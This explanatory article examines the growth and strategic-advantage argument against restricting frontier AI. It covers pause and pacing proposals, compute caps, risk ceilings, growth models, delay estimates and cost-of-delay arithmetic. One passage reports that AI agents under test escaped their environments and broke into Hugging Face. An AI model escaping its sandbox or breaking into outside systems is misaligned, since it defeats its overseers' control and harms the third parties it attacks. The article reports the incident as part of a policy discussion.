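# The growth and strategic-advantage case against restricting frontier AI development

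## The argument and the restrictions it opposes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A small number of companies do that work, and most of the leading ones are American. Since 2023 researchers, politicians and, lately, the heads of those companies have argued over whether to slow it down. Proposals range from a waiting period of some weeks to a complete halt. One influential argument against any such limit is that slowing frontier AI would forfeit decades of productivity growth and scientific progress, and would pass leadership to a rival who did not slow down. The rival its proponents have in mind is nearly always China.

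In political speech the argument often shrinks to a phrase. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Advanced AI will raise economic growth and speed up science.
2. Those gains depend on advances at the frontier, which a restriction would withhold.
3. The losses from delay are large, and nobody recovers them later.
4. A restriction would not bind rivals, and leadership once lost is hard to regain.
5. These losses outweigh what the restriction buys.

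The conclusion is that governments should not restrict frontier AI development. A restriction here means any binding limit, so a slowdown that a company chooses for itself does not count.

One can accept some of these premises and reject others. Premises 1 to 3 form an economic argument that would apply even if there were only one country. Premise 4 could hold even if AI produced hardly any growth, provided it mattered enough for military power. Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI may still doubt premise 2, because firms and hospitals could keep adopting today's models during a pause. Premise 4 looks weaker if the American advantage lies mostly in chips, as Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*. Premise 5 is a comparison, so a growth forecast alone cannot establish it. Two people with the same forecast will disagree about a pause if one puts the chance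 of an AI catastrophe near zero and the other puts it at one in four.

### Growth, compounding and discounting

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. It counts a new medicine at its price but leaves out most of what the extra years of life are worth to the patient. GDP figures can therefore miss much of the benefit described in the scientific half of premise 1.

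Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labor and capital, and growth economists usually use it to measure technology. If a country's workforce and stock of machines both grow by 1 percent while output grows by 2 percent, TFP has risen by about 1 percent. A boom in data-center construction can raise GDP through investment alone, before the AI models run there have raised TFP.

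Growth compounds because each year's increase builds on the last. American GDP per person has risen by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a record that Jones (2026) finds strikingly steady in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2 percent growth and in under 18 at 4 percent. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent.

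If an economy produces 100 this year and AI would raise its growth from 2 percent to 4, output will be 104 next year and 148 in ten years. If a restriction delays that change by one year, the figures are 102 and 145 instead. The gap starts at 2 and widens by 4 percent a year, because the delayed economy grows at the same rate from a lower base. Economists call a lasting change in the growth rate a growth effect and a one-time rise in output a level effect. If AI instead had a level effect of 10 percent, a year's delay would lose that 10 percent for only one year. Premise 3 is therefore much stronger if AI changes the growth rate than if it raises output once.

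Discounting means valuing future income less than present income. At a discount rate of 5 percent, 100 dollars ten years from now are worth about 61 today. The opportunity cost of delay is the sum of the lost benefits, each discounted back to the present. In the example, that sum is 2/(r − 0.04), where r is the discount rate, if growth stays at 4 percent forever. At 5 percent it comes to 200, or two years of current output. At 7 percent it comes to 67. A difference of two percentage points in the discount rate can thus change the estimated cost of the same one-year delay threefold, so a headline figure for that cost means little unless the rate is given.

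### Six kinds of restriction

Many of the concrete proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress and wants it slowed. Its members use "pacing" to mean slowing capability gains without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. They have also proposed outright pauses.

A full pause stops all improvement of frontier capabilities, including in models that companies keep for internal use, but customers keep the models they already have. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, see it as a stopgap and suggest that a government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute (the chips, data centers and electricity that train and run AI models) on serving customers. Taken literally, this rule would also stop safety research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, therefore also models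 a pause in which the research compute freed by the pause goes to safety work, though an inspector would have to confirm that it does.

A compute cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go into capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that uses 64 percent of its compute this way, and they estimate the effect of a 15 percent cap. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. Sorting the jobs seems to be the hard part, since Larsen and Dean admit that capability work is difficult to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

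Under a minimum safety share, a company must devote a fixed part of its compute to safety research. Lifland and colleagues give 25 percent as an example and pair it with a 70 percent minimum for customers, which leaves 5 percent for building stronger models. They would also make companies publish nearly all the code and results of the safety work, so that auditors need not judge what counts as safety. The customer minimum accounts for most of the slowdown. Gan also models a safety share without a customer minimum. In that model, the company takes all the safety compute from what it uses to serve customers, and capability research continues at the same speed.

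A waiting period bars companies from using a new model for AI research until some time has passed. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their more capable successors. Amodei has proposed an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes this as a first step but wants a longer period; the August proposal from Lifland and colleagues had suggested nine months. A related rule, which elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, call a freeze, bars any model above a set level of ability from doing AI research, however much time has passed.

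Under a risk ceiling, the regulator limits danger directly by setting a maximum catastrophe hazard, which is the chance per month that AI causes an irreversible disaster given that none has happened yet. Third-party assessors judge whether a company is under the limit. Lifland and colleagues use 1 percent a month per company as their example. Gan calculates that a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a yearly probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Because the limit applies to each company, five companies at the ceiling would together have a yearly probability of about 45 percent, if their hazards add. These probabilities are high for a safety rule, so its proposers probably expect unrestricted development to be very dangerous.

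The last kind is a tools-only rule, which permits AI tools and prohibits AI agents. A tool assists a person who does the work, while an agent does the work itself with little supervision. The rule limits what AI may do on its own, but not necessarily how capable it becomes. Its economic cost would therefore come mainly from lost automation, and would affect products already in wide use, including coding agents.

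The two designs would also leave regulators uncertain about different things. Gan points out that rules on dividing compute fix when capabilities arrive and let the risk vary, whereas a ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. For premise 3, this means nobody can say in advance how much delay a risk ceiling would cause. It may be short if safety research goes well, or last years if it goes badly.

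### How much delay the rules would cause

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from some of these measures. Its milestones include a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could fully automate AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI research speeds up as AI takes over more of it.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
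|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late, other research continues | 2 to 3 days, to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to a Superhuman AI Researcher, about 4 weeks to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to a Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland |
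| 15 percent compute cap from January 2027 | About a year, to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

The estimates in the first three rows are medians, and those for the longer waiting period come from very wide distributions. They also make the generous assumption that the waiting period covers every incremental improvement to a model. Larsen and Dean call their figure for the cap a rough estimate. All four estimates depend on the group's own model of how AI speeds up AI research, so they are best read as a ranking of the measures by size.

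The first row describes something Anthropic has done. Amodei announced in November that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In Lifland's model, such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both judgments can be right, because the delay could make Anthropic fall behind its competitors but barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive, as its other research continued in the meantime.

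A waiting period has a different effect because it applies to every new model. Researchers have to work with older AI assistants at each step, so the later milestone is delayed more than the earlier one.

These numbers affect both sides of premise 5, because a two-month delay means two months of lost benefits but also two more months for safety research. Opponents of restriction overstate the harm of a 14-day waiting period if they base their estimate on a full pause, and supporters are also wrong if they expect 14 days to improve safety much.

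### From the pause letter to the second essay

The dispute took its present form in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading laboratories did. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun objected at the time that a halt would hold back useful research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the idea also "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and Amodei compares studying alignment on them to doing human psychology with bacteria.

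American policy turned toward speed in January 2025. On the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required reporting from developers of the most powerful models. Seventeen months later he restored part of what he had removed, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports that he called off the signing of an oversight order on May 21, 2026 because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The version he signed on June 2 lets the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, but participation is voluntary for developers, according to Newsday.

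David Sacks, the White House "AI czar" until March, warned in the same weeks against going further. He said overregulation could make the United States lose a six-to-nine-month lead over China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

Pressure in the other direction came from inside the industry. In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed an open letter asking the government to help create ways to pace automated AI development. Over the summer, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No one was hurt, but in his September essay Amodei cites the incident as one of two reasons he changed his mind, arguing that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. His other reason is that AI had begun to speed up its own development,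 starting roughly that summer.

The essay, published on September 12, proposed that companies give outside evaluators the access an employee has, that democratic governments and their companies coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and said his company would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk also agreed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company build most of the frontier models with which the United States is racing China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

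Trump responded on September 13, telling reporters at a golf tournament in Ireland that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also reports that he allowed for some guardrails, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and said that winning would itself help with the risks. China called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

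By the end of the month, Trump and six AI companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Federal policy in this period thus added oversight twice and left it optional both times, as an administration would if it accepted premise 4 but wanted some safeguards.

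On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing in general. Along with the six-week delay, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try a 14-day waiting period on its own frontier models.

### Who makes the case, and how much of it Amodei accepts

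Elected officials make the argument mainly through premise 4. House Speaker Mike Johnson wants "some guardrails" but says losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. Commentators argued similarly in September. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump's instinct, and Kumar (2026) opposed pacing in a TIME essay, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*. Among researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, has forecast growth of 30 percent a year or more and argued that the United States must stay ahead.

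Economists and think tanks mostly supply the numbers, and the think tank RAND has modeled what a restriction would cost in output. The economists who expect faster growth do not all oppose restrictions. Jones thinks growth could eventually exceed 5 percent a year if AI automates nearly everything, yet also takes the catastrophic risks seriously. (Jones has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic since June 30, 2026, after finishing the article.)

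Sacks's position is narrower than his June warning suggests. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies to go ahead and slow down if they wished, but rejected the antitrust waiver and government approval process they had asked for in return. He said the waiver would let them "form a cartel", and that product liability and market pressure should discipline them instead. He thus objects to government restriction and collusion but not to a voluntary slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with premise 4. If a few months' lead over China is as valuable as Sacks said in June, the United States loses it just as surely when its best laboratories slow down voluntarily.

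Amodei agrees with the opponents of restriction on many points. In the September essay, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly accelerate growth. He also illustrates premise 3 with the death of his father from a disease that became curable a few years later, a loss that no later growth makes up for. He warns that declining to build the technology may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers. In the November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

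The disagreement is over premise 5, and over premise 4 in cases where companies and governments slow down together. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI systems and is not fixed. Researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from today's models, unlike those of 2023. An extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could therefore greatly reduce the danger, and Amodei believes that coordinated pacing could provide that time while preserving the American lead. The plan includes keeping export controls on China in place.

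Lifland accepts the worry about China but draws a different conclusion. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if China refused, and then as slowly as competition allowed. Amodei's middle course works only if a delay short enough to preserve the lead is also long enough to make the next models safe. That depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan notes nobody has measured.

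## How much growth AI could add

Economists' estimates for premise 1 vary widely. In the lowest well-known estimate, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth over a decade, while in the highest, the world economy grows by more than 30 percent a year. Part of the gap comes from disagreement over how capable AI will become. At least as much comes from disagreement over how much the work AI cannot do limits the economic benefit of the work it can.

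### Three ways AI enters a growth model

A growth model is a set of equations relating output to labor, capital and technology. It can represent AI as automating tasks, adding workers or producing ideas.

Economists model automation by splitting production into tasks, such as drafting a contract or laying a brick, each done by either a person or a machine. Firms switch a task to machines when machines become cheaper than people. AI makes machines the cheaper option for more tasks.

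AI adds workers when a system can do a whole job as well as a person. Firms can then run as many copies as they can pay for. The human workforce grows only as fast as the population, but an AI workforce grows with investment, so an economy could use its output to add workers.

Ideas matter most for long-run growth, because a new idea can raise productivity everywhere at once. Economists describe research with an idea production function:

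growth rate of A = c × I^λ × A^(−φ)

Here A is the level of technology, measured by TFP, I is the amount of research and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures the effect of doing more research at a given time, and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors showed in 2020 that ideas get harder to find quite fast. For example, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

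According to Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Bloom's work implies a ratio λ/φ of about 0.32 for the American economy. If research input grows by 4 percent a year, TFP growth settles at 0.32 times that, or about 1.3 percent. A one-time tenfold increase in research would eventually leave technology about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been (10^0.32 ≈ 2.1), but growth would gradually return to its earlier rate. A fixed number of AI research assistants, however large, would therefore raise the level of technology without permanently raising its growth rate, which would require the amount of AI research to keep growing.

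### The low case

The economist Daron Acemoglu produced the standard low estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which circulated in 2024 and appeared in a journal in 2025. The estimate rests on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which small improvements that make some tasks cheaper raise total factor productivity (TFP) by those tasks' share of the economy times their average cost saving.

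Acemoglu used two studies to estimate the share of tasks. One found that language models could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and the other that automation would pay for itself in 23 percent of such cases, which gives 4.6 percent. For the saving, he took an average reduction in labor costs of 27 percent from early experiments. Labor is a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is 14.4 percent. Multiplying the share by the saving gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu suspected that even this was too high, because the experiments mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI.

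The AI agents of 2026 have made several of these inputs outdated. The 23 percent came from a study of image-recognition systems and the costs of building them, so it is weak evidence about general-purpose agents. The 27 percent came from experiments in which an AI tool helped a person write or answer customers, whereas an agent that does the whole task can remove most of the labor cost. The 20 percent dates from 2023, when models could not work alone for long. By April 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80 percent reliability, which most forecasters had not expected until the end of the year, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

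If automation is now profitable in all of the exposed tasks and the average saving has doubled, the same formula gives 20 percent times 28.8 percent, or 5.8 percent over ten years. That is nearly nine times the original estimate but under 0.6 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of Acemoglu's inputs in 2024 and arrived at 0.7 points a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also keeps the formula but updates the data, counting a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities.

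Even with better inputs, the formula omits faster research, because it measures only how much cheaper today's tasks become. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's whole economic impact but set aside the most important channels. The objection is fair for forecasts that run past ten years but weaker within ten years, since a discovery made in 2030 may take most of a decade to reach the market.

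### The high case

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output exceeding its previous maximum by more than 30 percent in a single year. An economy growing at that rate doubles in under three years. They give three arguments that AI could cause explosive growth, all of which require AI that can replace people across most or all of the economy, including in physical work.

Their main argument combines the idea production function with investment. Suppose machines and AI do all the work, including the research, and the economy doubles its stock of both. The additional machines double output by themselves, and the additional research raises TFP by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Output therefore rises 2.5-fold, which pays for an even larger expansion in the next round, and growth speeds up. This loop does not run today because every stage needs people, and investment cannot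 double their number. With the 0.32 estimate, growth still accelerates if doubling the machines less than doubles output, as long as it raises output at least 1.6-fold.

Another argument is that AI could speed up growth even without new ideas. If AI workers cost little enough to build, an economy can expand its workforce by 30 percent a year just by saving and investing. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing hardware needed to match a human brain would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. In their model, a saving rate of 20 percent would then be enough to expand the workforce that fast, and many Western countries have saved that much in the past. The cost estimate is less certain, because it relies on a guess about how much computation a brain does and assumes software that uses computation as efficiently as a brain.

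Their remaining argument is that if firms automated a large part of the economy within a few years, output would jump during those years even if growth slowed afterwards.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) reach a similar result in a model where automation moves from simpler tasks to more complex ones. If there is a most complex task and machines reach it, growth accelerates sharply and wages collapse. If task complexity has no limit and enough of the work is very complex, there is always some work left for people.

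In a 2021 review, Tom Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, given sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even, but they warn against confidence in that number because it depends on applying economic models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. They also say regulation could prevent explosive growth, though they think this would take lasting global coordination.

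### Bottlenecks

Most growth economists accept this mathematics but doubt that its starting condition will be met soon. Their objection goes back to William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did in Beethoven's day. As factories became more productive, their goods became cheap, and a growing share of spending went to services whose productivity had hardly risen. Growth in the whole economy therefore depended more and more on these slow sectors. Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in a model where growth can stay limited even when automation is nearly complete, if the remaining tasks are essential.

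For example, a consultant who works 40 hours a week and spends one hour drafting and one hour checking each report finishes 20 reports a week. If AI drafts the reports instantly, the consultant can spend all 40 hours checking and finish 40, doubling output. If the AI then becomes a thousand times better at drafting, the consultant still finishes 40, because each report still takes an hour to check. After that, output grows only as fast as checking gets faster.

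Human verification may be the bottleneck that lasts longest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99 percent of the work, the 1 percent that is essential human oversight would hold growth back.

Drafting and checking are perfect complements, because more of one cannot make up for less of the other. Economists measure such relations with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 for perfect complements. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task would be enough to make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3 and derive a formula for the most extreme kind of automation. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

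(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so making it free and unlimited would raise GDP by less than 1 percent. Cognitive labor, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, accounts for about a third of GDP. Automating all of it would raise GDP by 19 percent in total, spread over the years the change takes. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Charles Jones's article, cites the same 19 percent as a reason to expect modest effects for a decade or two.

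The figure depends heavily on σ. With σ at 0.5 the gain from automating cognitive work is 50 percent, and with σ at 0.75 output more than triples. The formula also holds the rest of the economy fixed, so the people whose work AI takes over do nothing afterwards, as if the consultant left the freed 20 hours unused. If the displaced half of the workforce instead moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the same model with σ at 0.3 would give a gain of about 48 percent. Many displaced workers would be worse at those jobs, as an accountant might be at electrical work, so the true figure is probably between 19 and 48 percent. Even the higher figure is a one-time increase in output. Spread over 20 years, it would add about 2 points a year to growth, after which growth would return to its earlier rate.

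The historical record so far supports the economists. An ordinary desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American growth has stayed near 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti nevertheless estimate that 87 percent of TFP growth since 1950 would have been lost if no more tasks had been automated after that year. On their account, growth stayed steady because machines kept improving quickly while people remained essential to a shrinking set of tasks. The estimate is rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the estimated advantage of machines over people in annual productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

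They then simulate the future with an idea production function based on Bloom's estimates, as Erdil and Besiroglu do. The two sides therefore agree on how hard ideas are to find but differ over how soon machines can take on the last tasks. If machines keep improving relative to people at the rate seen across American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In that scenario, it hardly matters for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks always need a person. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people, at which point the model no longer applies.

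| Estimate | Size | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66 percent more TFP after ten years | Some existing tasks get cheaper |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points more TFP growth a year for a decade | Same method, larger inputs |
| Jones and Tonetti, business as a whole | Growth of 2.5 percent a year by 2075 | Machines improve at their past rate |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | Growth of nearly 10 percent a year by 2040 | All machines improve as computers have |
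| Erdil and Besiroglu | Growth above 30 percent a year, about even odds by 2100 | AI replaces people in most or all tasks |

Those who expect faster growth mostly reply that AI will remove many bottlenecks at around the same time. Earlier machines each did a narrow job, so every new task needed a new invention, but a system that learns as flexibly as a person could take over many of the remaining tasks within a few years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concedes that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he expects that narrow progress in AI research would soon produce generally capable models. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disputes a version of Jones and Tonetti's paper in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario, and predicts at least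 30 percent by then, expecting automation to come earlier than they allow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a theoretical model of linked innovations in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to weak links, the hard-to-automate tasks that hold back growth. This is right about the models, but they don't show how soon a machine can rewire an old house or calm a confused patient at night. That depends on robotics and machine learning, about which economists have no special knowledge. A defender of premise 1 who predicts growth far above 5 percent in the next decade or so has to argue that such work will be automated too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated before growth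 accelerates, which delays the large gains.

### What the productivity figures show

American businesses outside farming produced 2.4 percent more per hour worked in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated December 8. For the quarter alone, the annualized growth rate was 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year, well above the 1.5 percent average from 2007 to 2019 but almost the same as the 2.2 percent average since 1947. Over the past year, productivity rose by 5 percent in nonfinancial corporations but fell slightly in manufacturing.

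Little can be concluded from one strong quarter. The preliminary estimate for the same quarter was 3.6 percent, and the yearly figure was 2.1 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In March 2026 the bureau had put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 5.2 percent. Later revisions must have lowered that number, because 4.9 percent is now a six-year high. An effect of the size Acemoglu predicted would not show up in data that move this much.

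Output per hour also differs from TFP, since it rises whenever workers get more equipment. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports that AI-related developments could be driving about a third of American growth. That share is weak evidence for premise 1, because data-center construction counts toward GDP whether or not it raises productivity.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), judge that AI has had little effect on aggregate productivity so far and that the productivity pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They finished most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. Companies give AI more credit. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that executives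 increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though the effect is not clear in aggregate data. Executives have reasons to tell investors that their AI spending is paying off, but gains in a minority of firms could be real and still too small to show up nationally. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026), productivity gains from technological revolutions run into frictions and take time.

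The statistics are some evidence against Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, in which income per person is already growing by 4.2 percent a year at the start. By 2030 their slow and fast scenarios are about 4 points apart. That gap would be visible even in noisy data, so this part of the dispute may be settled within a few years.

### How past forecasts have fared

Forecasters have predicted AI's economic effects rather well but its capabilities badly. Todd, a writer on AI who had himself made formal predictions, scored 18 months of forecasts in October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected that around 2054 AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems,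 a set of open questions in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

Short-range forecasts look better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median prediction for the end of 2025 was 40 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and the actual score was 40.7. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median prediction was 20 points too low. Todd had forecast 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, and models reached 94 percent by September. Errors seem to grow quickly with the length of the forecast, and arguments about growth usually cover at least ten years.

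Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. The lack of a large effect by 2026 fits both the view that bottlenecks will hold for decades and the view that they will give way around 2030. Even Todd, who is more bullish than most about capabilities, expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. So far, a large jump in measured ability has not brought a jump in output, which is a reason to be careful about turning benchmark scores into growth forecasts.

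The remaining disagreement is narrower than it looks from the spread of published numbers. In November 2026 Patel hosted Ege Erdil, co-author of the review of explosive growth and now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarizes their main dispute as how likely it is that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50.

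Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI can improve itself with a fixed supply of compute. The idea is that better models would find ways to use the same chips more efficiently, which would yield still better models, and perhaps ten years of progress would fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence in this. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Compute could be the bottleneck. If research needs new experiments on more chips as much as it needs clever researchers, a lack of hardware would soon hold back even a million AI researchers.

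Even Erdil's median date for full automation, the condition for explosive growth in the growth models, is 2040. Most people now employed will still be of working age then, and the date is far earlier than the slow scenario of Jones and Tonetti allows. Kokotajlo's forecast supports premise 1 more strongly, since it puts the largest gains within a few years. But Kokotajlo wants AI companies to slow down substantially, because he expects people to lose control of the systems otherwise, while Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause.

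## What a restriction or a delay would cost in output

The cost of a restriction is the difference between output without it and output with it, and depends heavily on what happens after the restriction ends. In a September 2026 forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann complained of not having seen great analysis of what a pause costs per unit of time. The closest analysis is RAND's 2025 model, which compares an economy that allows AI agents with one that allows only AI tools. Its results are easier to judge after some simpler arithmetic.

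### The arithmetic of delay

If Y(t) is output in year t without the restriction, Y*(t) is output with it and r is the discount rate, the opportunity cost of delay is

C = sum over all years t of [Y(t) − Y*(t)] / (1 + r)^t

The example is again an economy that produces 100 this year and in which AI would raise growth from 2 percent to 4. The discount rate is 8 percent, the one RAND mainly uses.

If a one-year pause permanently delays the AI boom by a year, output always stays a little lower than it would have been. After twenty years it is 215 instead of 219, and the discounted losses over that time add up to 26, about a quarter of one year's output.

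After a pause, growth may also exceed 4 percent for a while as output catches up. If growth of about 4.5 percent a year closes the gap evenly over the next four years, the total loss is only about 4.

If the restriction instead stays in force and holds growth at 2 percent, output reaches 149 after twenty years. The loss is 220, more than two years of current output.

| Restriction | Output in year 20 | Loss over 20 years | Loss with no end date |
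|---|---|---|---|
| None | 219 | 0 | 0 |
| One-year pause with catch-up | 219 | 4 | 4 |
| One-year pause without catch-up | 215 | 26 | 50 |
| Growth held at 2 percent for good | 149 | 220 | 900 |

Which policy costs more can depend on the time horizon. A rule that permanently lowered growth from 4 to 3.9 percent would cost 12 over twenty years, less than half as much as the one-year pause without catch-up. Over an unlimited horizon, the rule would cost 66, more than the pause.

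The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, describes the distinction between a delay and a slow-down in general terms. If v(t) is how well things are going at time t, a delay of δ years changes the path to v(t − δ), while a slow-down changes it to v(γt), with γ below 1. Growth of 2 percent instead of 4 is roughly a γ of one half, so the economy needs 20 years to reach the output it could have reached in 10, and 40 years to reach the output it could have reached in 20.

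Ord adds that a development that speeds up progress may be bound to happen eventually, in which case bringing it about early changes only its timing. Ord thinks this was probably true of farming, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. By the same reasoning, if a later government or another country would build advanced AI anyway, even a strict ban delays progress rather than permanently slowing it. Opponents of restriction who compound lost growth over several decades are therefore assuming that the restriction would hold nearly everywhere for that long.

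### Would the economy catch up?

Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) suggests that moving every kind of progress, from science to social norms, ahead by a year would have a lasting effect. If only some fields moved ahead, the others would hold them back. A restriction on frontier AI would mostly delay one field, so that field would probably make up some of the lost time afterward. Chips would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Guthmann lists other work that could continue, including fine-tuning existing models, improving the software around them and building new kinds of company to use them. A laboratory that resumed after a year would have better hardware and customers who were readier for its next model.

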